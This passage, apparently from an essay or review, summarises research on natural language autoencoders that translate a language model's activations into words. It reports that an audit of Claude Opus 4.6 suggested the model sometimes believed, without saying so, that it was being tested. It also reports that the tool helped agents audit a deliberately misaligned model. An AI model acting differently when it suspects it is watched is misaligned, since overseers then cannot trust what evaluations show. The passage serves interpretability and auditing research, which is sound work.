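One of Anthropic's newer tools raises the same problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly require the description to be faithful, so a fluent explanation could still be wrong. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers checked their audit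 findings with independent methods. They also tried the tool on a deliberately misaligned model, where agents equipped with it outperformed the baselines.
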